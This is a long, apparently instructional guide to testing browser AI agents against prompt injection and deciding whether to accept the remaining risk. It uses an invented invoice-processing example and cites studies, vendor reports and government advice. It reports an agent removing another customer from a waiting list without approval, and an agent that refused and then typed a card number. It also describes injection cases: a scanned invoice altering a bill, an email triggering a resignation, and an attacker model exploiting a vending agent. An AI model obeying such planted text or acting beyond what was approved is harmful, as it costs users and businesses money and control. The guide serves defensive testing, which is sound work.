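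If an attack works three times in ten, the developer who receives the report may try it twice, see nothing wrong and close it. The write-up has to prevent this by stating the configuration, the attempts, the successes, the consequence and the safeguard that failed. A finding from the wholesaler's test might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An instruction in a scanned invoice changes the amount on the draft bill |
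| Configuration | Versions of the product, browser and model, all settings, the agent's standing instructions, the form in which it received the page, and the date |
| Attempts | 10 with the wording frozen, after 14 trial runs that don't count |
| Successes | 3 saved drafts with the attacker's amount |
| The other 7 attempts | The agent entered the correct amount in 5, the vendor's classifier stopped it in 1, and it failed to finish in 1 |
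| Same invoice without the instruction | Entered correctly in 10 of 10 attempts |
| Consequence | The company overpays if the clerk misses the false amount |
| Safeguards that failed | The model's training, the scan of incoming content and the check on actions |
| Safeguards that held | The login could not send the payment |
| Evidence | Screenshots, saved drafts and the exact file, in a folder that only named people can open |

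The seven failed attempts need an explanation because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to security. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired each attack with a harmless task that required the same action. If an attack tried to make the agent download a file, for example, they also asked the agent openly to download one. If the agent couldn't do that either, they attributed the failed attack to a lack of ability and left it out of the defence rate. An invoice agent that can't read scans won't follow instructions in them, but an update that improves its reading could make it vulnerable.

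The researchers also traced each successful defence to one of four stages in the agent's work: interpreting the user's request, reading the page, planning, and carrying out the plan. In four of the six harnesses, fixed rules turned the plan into clicks and typing, and that last stage stopped no attacks. If a tester reports only that the agent entered a false amount, the developer won't know whether to repair the page reader, the planner or the check on actions.

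Testers should let each run finish, even after the agent refuses. In one case from the same study, a job application asked for a card number and the agent refused to give one. The agent then failed to notice that it had submitted the form, tried again several times, and eventually typed the number in. A tester who had stopped the run at the refusal would have recorded that the defence had worked.

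### Severity when part of the attack is missing

The company uses severity ratings to decide which findings to fix first. A rating normally depends on how much harm an attack could do and how easily someone could carry it out. Findings about browser agents are often hard to rate because the testers have shown only one of the two.

Testers sometimes find an injection that works but does no harm. For example, a planted line might make the invoice agent add the word "thanks" to a bill's notes. That is harmless, but it shows that an outsider can choose what the agent writes in the accounting system, and another attacker might choose a false note of approval. The harmful version may not work, because models often refuse harmful instructions while following innocent ones. Chen and colleagues found a large gap of this kind. Their revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the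 goal was only to change the agent's answer, but on 7.90% where the goal was to change something in an application. Testers should therefore try the harmful version before they settle the rating, and can mark the rating as provisional until then. Vendors revise their ratings too, as Perplexity did when it raised its classification of the flaw that ActiveFence had reported.

The opposite case is a dangerous access path without a working injection, and vendors disagree about how to treat it. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report on embedded pages. OpenAI and Firefox declined it because it lacked a full end-to-end injection, and Anthropic had not replied by April 2026. (The researchers' web page lists Firefox among those that hadn't replied as well, so its position is unclear.)

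It can be reasonable for a vendor to decline a report that shows an access path but not a complete attack. A browser agent is supposed to read pages and type into them, so the access path may be part of the intended design. The vendor may also receive many reports of things that could go wrong if the model were fooled, and a complete attack shows which of them matter and gives developers something to test a fix against. The model's resistance to injection is also a real safeguard, which testers shouldn't dismiss in their reports.

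The researchers answer that the path makes a firm browser rule depend on the model's resistance to injection. An attacker who later finds a better injection can reach everything the path leads to, and the vendor will then have to redesign the product in a hurry. The results for revised attacks support the researchers, since fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 0.49% of tasks and revised ones on 65.23%.

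OpenAI's rule makes some sense for deciding what to fix immediately, but it is a poor guide to what to record. A company's own report should list the path as a separate finding, give the worst consequence, and state that no injection has yet worked. If the agent's job doesn't need the path, the severity rating hardly matters, because the company can remove the path. For example, if the wholesaler's testers discover that the agent's login can change bank details after all, an administrator can remove that permission in a few minutes.

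A vendor that refuses coordinated disclosure can also leave its customers uninformed. In coordinated disclosure, researchers and the vendor agree on a publication date that gives the vendor time to fix the problems. The vendors affected by the four-zone study in January 2026 declined, and Trail of Bits gives that as one reason for not naming their products.

### Blocking the wording or closing the path

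The quickest fix is to block the attack the testers reported, for example by adding its wording to a filter or telling the agent to ignore such text. This is worth doing because criminals copy published attacks, but an attacker can reword the text in minutes. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email or banking.

Agents sometimes act unsafely on pages that contain no text a filter could find. *Harness Matters* included tests on deceptive pages with, for example, an out-of-place field for a card number but nothing to persuade the agent to fill it in. The text version of Browser Use took the unsafe action 41.27% of the time on these pages, compared with 36.30% when the page included persuasion. *Harness Matters* suggests that obvious attack wording sometimes makes a model more cautious.

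A stricter filter also interrupts more legitimate work. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general model at detecting planted instructions, but it raised false alarms on about 14% to 15% of clean pages. At that rate, a clerk with forty invoices a day would get about six false alarms. Perplexity's new text detector, trained for the purpose, raised false alarms on 1.35% to 7.40% of pages, depending on the page's format.

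Closing the path means the attack can't do its damage even if the agent obeys. If Comet's harness had prevented the assistant from opening the user's email during a task on a stranger's page, none of the five attacks in the audit could have reached the email, whatever their wording. A similar rule for code repositories would have stopped BioShocking. But some users want an assistant to read a page and then look something up in their email, which the email rule would block. As a compromise, LayerX proposes that the agent ask before it reads anything from a signed-in account. This keeps the feature but relies on the user to pay attention.

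For the scanned invoice, the wholesaler could add a warning about scans to the agent's standing instructions, which might reduce successful attacks from three in ten to one in ten. Or it could send all scans to the clerk, which would remove the risk of planted instructions in scans but require some typing. It would be sensible to send scans to the clerk at first and return them to the agent only if a later version does much better.

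The two kinds of repair also need different retests. A removed permission needs only a quick check with the agent's login. A repair that only makes the agent more resistant takes longer to check:

1. Run the original attack again, many more times than before. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 11%, so ten clean runs could easily be luck. With thirty clean runs, the chance of that is about 3%.
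2. Try variations in wording, position, language and file type. In the *BrowseSafe* tests, detectors did worst on attacks that used languages other than English.
3. Give a tester who knows about the repair a day to get round it.
4. Run the ordinary invoices again, to check that the agent still enters them correctly.

### Continuous testing by vendors

Vendors change their agents too often for an annual test to be enough, and the larger vendors now search for attacks continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack its browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for success. The attacker proposed an injection, and a simulator predicted how the agent would respond, including its reasoning. The attacker could then revise the injection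 and try again several times before committing to a final version. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so access to it should help OpenAI find attacks before they do.

In one attack that OpenAI found, the user's inbox contained a hostile email. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the model's instructions and other safeguards. The company gave no success rates from before or after the update, and said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

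OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker. GPT-Red trained against a group of defending models, which earned rewards for resisting it while still finishing their tasks, since a model could otherwise become safe by doing nothing. On a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had studied, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

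OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is an impressive result, but the model had trained against GPT-Red, so a buyer can't infer from it how the model handles attacks from elsewhere. Sol failed on 3.1% of the injections in Gray Swan's benchmark. Those injections were indirect, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they are closer to what a browser agent will face.

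The laboratories disagree about how much human testers still add to automated testing. Anthropic stated in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, and its own team continuously probes its browser agent. GPT-Red's result, eight months later, suggests the opposite. It may reflect a better attacker, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had. An organisation that has the resources for both human and automated testing should use them together.

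Bug bounties bring in outside researchers whom the vendor didn't choose, but what they report depends on what the programme accepts. If a programme applied the standard OpenAI applied to the Washington findings, researchers would earn nothing for reporting an open access path and would have a reason to look for something else.

### When to test again

*Harness Matters* shows that changing the software around the model, called the harness, can matter as much as changing the model, so both are reasons to retest. The researchers ran six open-source harnesses with seven models each on 505 attack tasks, which included harmful requests from users as well as hostile pages. With GPT-4o as the model, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of the attacks it was capable of carrying out, and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.89%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are out of date, but the gap is still a reason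 not to assume that a result from one harness applies to another.

An upgrade can make an agent less secure. Across the seven models, Skyvern 1.0 resisted 78.20% of attacks, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 58.01%. Prompt injections in web pages succeeded 8.04% of the time against the older version and 39.79% against the newer one. Skyvern 2.0 was the most capable of the six harnesses, so a company that tested only whether the agent did its job would have seen an improvement and missed the loss of security.

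A better model doesn't always help either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average defence rate of the seven models, but in Agent-E its rate was 75.19%, lower than GPT-4o's 83.79%. A few lines of instructions can also matter. Skyvern 1.0 stopped 70.73% of the remaining web attacks at the planning stage, but only 54.05% after the researchers removed a reminder of the user's goal from its planning instructions.

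The format in which the agent receives a page is also part of the harness, and a vendor might change it unannounced. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano detected planted instructions with an F1 score of 78.43 on its best text format and 37.53 on screenshots of the same pages.

For the wholesaler, the following events should trigger a retest:

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| The company or vendor repairs a finding | The original attack, its variations and ordinary invoices |
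| The vendor changes the model, including the one that takes over when a filter blocks a request | All 50 scenarios |
| The vendor releases a new version of the product or changes how the agent reads pages | A short set first, then all 50 if any result gets worse |
| Someone edits the agent's standing instructions | The planted-instruction scenarios and ordinary invoices |
| The agent gains a site, tool, permission or extension | The settings checks and new scenarios for the added path, after an update to the map |
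| Researchers publish a new class of attack on this product or a similar one | A new scenario based on that class |
| The clerk finds a false or unexplained draft | A scenario that recreates it |
| Six months pass without any of these | The settings checks, the short set and some new attacks |

The short set makes frequent retests practical. Ten scenarios with ten attempts each take about five hours at three minutes per attempt, so they can run overnight. The set should include every attack that has worked and a few that nearly did.

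A set like this gradually becomes less useful, because vendors train their models on known attacks and the agent may learn to resist those ten scenarios and little else. The testers should replace some of the scenarios each time and spend a few hours adapting the rest to the current version.

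## Deciding whether to accept the remaining risk

Repairs and retests never bring the risk to zero, so someone has to decide whether the organisation should accept what is left. At the wholesaler, the finance director decides, as the risk owner. The testers should not make this decision, because they would neither bear the loss from an attack nor gain from the time the agent saves. Suppose the clerk now handles all scanned invoices, and the testers have run 50 scenarios ten times each on the repaired set-up, with new attacks in place of the scans, and no attack succeeded.

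### Four possible answers

The finance director can refuse, narrow the use, run a pilot, or enable the agent for everyone who needs it.

Refusal makes sense when the worst outcome would be ruinous and no hard limit prevents it, or when the company can get the same benefit more simply. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to consider cutting a low-value process before they automate it with an agent. The wholesaler could ask its largest suppliers to send invoices as data files that the accounting system imports directly. No language model would read those files, so instructions planted in them would do nothing, although the accounting system could still accept a forged file.

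Narrowing keeps the uses that the evidence supports and drops the others, either temporarily or permanently. The wholesaler has already narrowed its plan by removing logins and scans. It could go further and let the agent read invoices only from suppliers the company has paid before.

In a pilot, a few people use the agent on real work until a set date, to answer a question the company wrote down at the start. The end date and the question distinguish a pilot from a launch with fewer users. The wholesaler could ask how many drafts need correcting, and whether the clerk still compares each draft with its invoice after two months.

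Approval to enable the agent covers only the set-up that the testers examined, so the decision isn't final. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and cutting them back after failures.

### What the risk owner signs

An acceptance record documents the decision. It names the risk owner and sets out the evidence, assumptions, conditions, expiry date and events that would end the permission early.

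NIST, the American standards agency, has detailed public rules for such a decision. Its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) is for federal agencies, though other organisations can use it voluntarily. It works roughly like this:

1. The system's owner assembles a package for a senior manager, called the authorising official. The package holds the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, a plan for fixing the remaining weaknesses, and a summary.
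2. The authorising official, or a representative, works out how much risk the system carries and how to respond.
3. If the response is a repair, the assessors check it and add their new findings without changing the original ones. If the response is to accept a weakness, it stays in the reports and the organisation watches for changes in the risk.
4. The authorising official accepts the remaining risk or refuses. A representative can do the analysis but can't take this step, because NIST doesn't let the official delegate it.
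5. The decision goes to the system's owner with its terms and conditions, the date on which it runs out, and any events that call for a review.

The ban on delegation is worth copying. In many companies an IT administrator could turn on a browser agent with one setting, without being responsible for the payments it might affect. NIST also has a new authorising official review the file and sign again. A new finance director at the wholesaler should do the same.

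Assumptions, the untested beliefs that the decision depends on, are the easiest part of the record to leave out. The wholesaler, for example, assumes that the clerk will check drafts as carefully in June as in January.

Under NIST's rules, the official can also withdraw an authorisation, for instance if the organisation breaks the terms attached to it or stops monitoring the system properly. Withdrawal should have fewer and more serious triggers than retesting. A new product version calls for a retest, while a false bill reaching the payment list is a reason to switch the agent off before investigating.

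Most organisations will be using someone else's product, and NIST has a shorter procedure for this called an authorization to use. The customer reads the provider's security evidence and considers how old it is and whether the provider's environment matches the customer's own. The customer can ask the provider for more information or controls, and add its own controls if the provider declines. The customer remains accountable for the risk to its own operations.

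NIST designed the authorization to use for systems that another federal body has already authorised, and the buyer of a browser agent may not get such complete evidence. A system card provides some of it, usually for the vendor's settings. NIST lets an authorization to use run without an end date, but expects the provider to tell the customer about significant changes. A company should still set an end date if its agent may change overnight.

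### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act requires providers to judge whether residual risk is acceptable, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 9, they must run a continuing risk management process, removing or reducing risks through design as far as is technically feasible and adding controls for those they can't remove. The residual risk must then be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, though the article gives no figure for what counts as acceptable.

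This duty doesn't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 9, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the same dates apply to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems.

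Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Entering invoices isn't one of them, but shortlisting job applicants on a recruitment site probably is. A company in the EU that uses an agent for invoices still has a lighter duty, already in force, to support its staff's understanding of AI.

### Government advice on agents

The guidance from the Australian agency and its partners is stricter than the AI Act about ordinary office work, though it isn't law. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

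One of its invented scenarios resembles the wholesaler's first plan. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. With an expiry date, someone would at least have had to look at those permissions again.

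In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. A draft bill is easier to correct, because staff can delete it any time before the weekly payment.

Entering invoices probably doesn't count as a low-risk, non-sensitive task on a strict reading, because invoices contain bank details and lead to payments. The wholesaler can reasonably argue that its agent produces only drafts and that a person releases the money, but it should write this argument in the record, where an auditor can disagree with it.

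The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped write that guidance, has also published its own advice on prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query. Risk owners therefore need to know that some risk will remain whichever product they buy, and should be wary of any seller who claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

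David C also passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A supplier can ask the wholesaler for money but can't approve the request or change another supplier's bill. The agent's draft-only login nearly meets this standard, but a hostile invoice could still make the agent alter someone else's draft. The company could fix this by letting the login create drafts but not edit saved ones, leaving any corrections to the clerk.

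In a post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC says that before connecting an agent to real systems, organisations should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. It also says the people in these roles should have both the power and the incentive to step in. This could be difficult at a small company, where the finance director may fill most of the roles and also want the savings. Letting the clerk switch the agent off without asking permission would help.

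In August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC issued interim advice that organisations shouldn't rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). It said they should also be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting off its network access. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, and that would be a good time to review any risk acceptance a company has already signed.

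### Estimating the loss from planted instructions

An expected loss is the average cost of a year if that year could be repeated many times. It is a crude figure, but the company has to write down what it believes about attacks to calculate it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the wholesaler is considering the agent for all ten branches. One clerk in each branch handles forty invoices a day for 250 days a year, and each invoice is a separate session.

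1. Ten clerks with forty invoices a day make 100,000 sessions a year.
2. One session in 5,000 contains a planted instruction, which gives 20 exposures.
3. The clean retest leaves an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of attempts that succeed, and 6% on the share of scenarios that can be broken. Multiplying each by 20 gives 0.12 or 1.2 hijacks a year, where a hijack is an attack that the agent obeys.
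4. Each hijack creates a false bill that the clerk misses, at a cost of $40,000. The expected loss is therefore $4,800 or $48,000 a year.

The lower figure comes from treating an exposure as another random attempt from the same pool as the test. The higher figure is safer to plan with because it comes from treating the exposure as a new kind of attack and assuming that any kind that can work will work the first time.

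Both figures start from upper bounds, so the true loss from attacks like those in the test could be close to zero. The figures could also be too low, because using the bounds for the planted-instruction scenarios alone, 1% and 10%, would raise the losses to $8,000 and $80,000. Forged invoices and honest mistakes need separate estimates. For forged invoices, the company should count only the extra loss that the agent causes, because criminals would send them anyway.

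If the agent saves two minutes on each invoice, after allowing for the clerk's check, it saves about 3,300 hours a year, or $100,000 at $30 an hour. On these figures, enabling the agent looks worthwhile even with a loss of $80,000, before counting the cost of running and testing it. But most of what should worry the finance director doesn't show up in the average.

### What a payment cap changes

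The agent can't send payments, but the company can limit the losses its drafts might cause. Suppose the accounting system holds any payments to one supplier above $2,000 a week until a manager approves them. If the manager stops every false payment above that limit, a hijack costs at most $2,000 in a week, and the expected loss drops from $4,800 or $48,000 to $240 or $2,400.

The cap divides the loss by 20, whichever bound is right. More testing would be slower and give a smaller reduction. Lowering the bound on scenarios tenfold, from 6% to 0.6%, would require the agent to resist attacks in 500 different scenarios, which would take 250 hours to run.

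The cap has to apply to a supplier's weekly total. If it applied to each bill, an attacker could have the agent create twenty bills of $2,000. A weekly total works well because the agent can't change bank details, so the money can go only to an existing supplier. But a dishonest supplier could still take $2,000 every week until someone noticed, and investigating a hijack takes staff time, which a cap doesn't limit.

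A low cap also creates work for managers. If a tenth of the invoices need approval, managers across the ten branches will see about forty a day. Managers who approve that many ordinary invoices may approve a false one too, so the company should look at its past payments before choosing the cap.

### Why exposure is the weakest number

The bounds come from a test, and the company can estimate the cost of a false bill from its accounts, but it has no comparable evidence for the figure of one exposure in 5,000 sessions. A wholesaler can't use Perplexity's collection of planted instructions from live websites to estimate how many such instructions will reach its invoice mailbox.

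The answer is very sensitive to this guess:

| Sessions exposed | Exposures a year | Expected loss at 0.6% | Expected loss at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | $480 | $4,800 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | $4,800 | $48,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 200 | $48,000 | $480,000 |

A pilot can't quickly show that the attack rate is below 1 in 5,000 sessions. By the rule of three, the company would need 15,000 sessions without an attack to support that claim, which would take one clerk a year and a half. Even with no attacks, a three-month pilot of about 2,500 sessions could rule out only rates above about 1 in 830. The company would also have to recognise any attacks, and detectors miss some.

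The agent itself may also change the rate. Few people will attack an invoice agent nobody knows about, but a fraudster who succeeds once will come back and may tell others. A low count in the first quarter is therefore weak evidence that the fourth will be low too. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks and their early attempts may leave traces. At the wholesaler, a sudden rise in blocked web requests would be a warning even if every bill so far was correct.

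A finance director who doesn't trust the exposure figure can instead calculate how many exposures would cancel out the saving. With the cap in place and the 6% bound, each exposure costs $120 on average, so the expected loss would reach the $100,000 saving only at about 830 exposures a year, or one session in 120. It is easier to judge whether exposures will stay below that rate than whether the rate is exactly 1 in 5,000.

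### One message to many inboxes

The calculation so far treats the 20 exposures as separate events. But a dishonest supplier could write one message and send it to all ten branches, twice in the same week. Every branch runs the same model with the same instructions, so the copies would tend to succeed or fail together, as repeated attempts did in Anthropic's browser tests.

Without a cap, the 6% bound gives these two extremes:

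| | 20 unrelated attacks | 20 copies of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss in the year | 71% | 6% |
| Loss when it happens | Usually $40,000 or $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected loss | $48,000 | $48,000 |

The company could absorb a $40,000 loss in a bad year, but an $800,000 loss in one week would cancel eight years of savings and might close the business, even though the expected loss is the same. The real pattern would lie somewhere between these two cases, since a model may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

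A company-wide cap on payments to each supplier solves most of this problem. The company would then pay $2,000 in total on the 20 false bills, but it could pay $20,000 if each branch had its own cap. The weekly payment run also helps, because someone who looks at all ten branches' drafts together is more likely to notice that one supplier has sent every branch an unusual bill.

Vendors face the same problem on a larger scale, because an attack that works on one customer's agent may work on thousands of others in the same week. An insurer that covers many of those customers could receive their claims all at once.

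### What vendors and critics have decided

Anthropic released its Chrome extension in stages. When the preview began in August 2025, the company reported that attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations. In November it moved the extension to a beta for all Max subscribers. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* attributes the move to improvements in the model and its safeguards, and reports a success rate of about 1% against an attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The two rates come from different tests, and only the later one includes safeguards, so the fall from 23.6% to 1% overstates how much the model itself improved.

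Anthropic widened the release without calling the product safe, writing that 1% was still a "meaningful risk". Today, despite much lower attack rates, it still advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts. If the wholesaler chose this product, it would have to explain in its acceptance record why it was going against Anthropic's advice.

OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025 while calling prompt injection an unsolved problem. In December it acknowledged that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later decided to retire Atlas but continued with browser agents, and went on to give its Chrome extension more powers.

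Gartner, a technology advisory firm, recommended the opposite course in December 2025. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Their reasons, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, include planted instructions, stolen credentials and default settings that favour convenience over security. They also worried that agents would make expensive purchasing mistakes and that employees would have an agent complete their security training for them.

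Gartner's report had "for Now" in its title, and the products have changed a good deal in a year. A company that bases a ban on it today should check whether Gartner has revised the advice. Better administrative settings weaken the objection about defaults, but careless purchases are still just as possible.

The University of Washington researchers also advised against general use. After they presented their study in April 2026, Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* quoted a statement in which Kohlbrenner said, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." He warned even fairly expert users against trusting an agent in a browser that holds their email or bank logins. Roesner said that companies were releasing these products under competitive pressure and that making them safe was still an open question. The researchers considered the agents in Brave,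 Edge and Firefox safer, mainly because they could do less.

The high leak rates that SOPBench later found for Atlas and Comet support the researchers' objection to relying on a model to uphold a browser rule. Anthropic's lower attack rates suggest the risk is smaller with Claude, but they don't resolve that objection.

### Enabling now or waiting

These positions are closer than they look. Kohlbrenner warns about a browser that contains the user's own credentials, and Gartner's concerns about stolen logins and unwanted purchases also assume an agent with wide access. Even Anthropic advises caution with financial accounts. None of them was assessing an agent that has two logins and can't send money. They disagree most about the ordinary situation in which an employee installs an agent in the browser they use for everything, and the argument for waiting is strong there.

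Delay has a clear benefit when products improve quickly. The wholesaler's clerks already enter the invoices, so waiting another six months would cost the company only the lost savings, which are about $50,000 using the invented figures. In return, it might get a more resistant model, the NCSC's formal guidance, and perhaps a commercial product with some of the protections now found only in research systems.

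A company that waits for a fix for prompt injection may wait forever. SQL injection became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix. A company that decides to wait should therefore record what it is waiting for, such as a permission setting that the product lacks, and when it will review the decision.

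Staff may also evade a ban. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, calls a blanket ban futile because the technology is already in use throughout companies. A company with managed computers can block extensions quite effectively, but a clerk who secretly installs an agent in an everyday browser recreates the wholesaler's first plan without any of the safeguards. Before choosing a ban, the finance director should find out which extensions staff already have.

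In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security, and to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses for agents.

The choice depends mostly on whether a hard limit can make the worst outcome tolerable. The invoice agent's $2,000 cap does this, so the wholesaler doesn't need to know exactly how often the model fails. An agent that reads a director's private email and sends replies has no such limit, because nothing caps the damage one leaked message could do. Current attack rates are too uncertain to justify that use, and a company would do better to refuse it or remove the agent's ability to send.

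### The record for the invoice agent

On this evidence, the finance director should approve a pilot in one branch. The company would learn little more about errors by enabling all ten at once, and every branch would be exposed to the same message. At one exposure in 5,000 sessions, two pilots of this size would together encounter about one attack on average.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pilot with one clerk, from 4 January to 31 March 2027 |
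| Risk owner | The finance director, by name and signature |
| Questions to answer | How many drafts need correcting, how much time the agent saves, and whether the clerk keeps checking |
| Evidence | The retest, with no successes in 500 attempts, and its exact versions and settings. The original report, including the scanned invoice that worked three times in ten. The results of the clerk's test with eight forgeries |
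| Not tested | A malicious extension, a break-in at the vendor, and false details in memory |
| Assumptions | About one session in 5,000 contains an attack, the clerk compares every draft with its invoice, and any model that takes over from the usual one is no weaker |
| Risk accepted | False bills of up to $2,000 a week for each supplier, and disclosure of the invoices if someone takes over the browser |
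| Official advice | Agencies recommend low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only. The company considers drafts low-risk because staff can delete them before payment, but accepts that invoices contain bank details |
| Conditions | The login creates drafts and can't edit saved ones. The mailbox can't send, only two sites open, memory is off, and the profile has no other extensions. Scans and new suppliers go to the clerk, and the supplier cap covers the whole company |
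| Switch off at once if | A planted instruction produces a bill that reaches the payment list, the login gains a new permission, logging fails, or the clerk misses two test forgeries in a month |
| Who can switch it off | The clerk, the finance director or the IT administrator, by disabling the agent's accounting login |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the finance director signs a new record |

The IT administrator should set the agent's accounting login to expire on the same day. If everyone is too busy in March to review the pilot, the agent will stop working instead of carrying on without approval.
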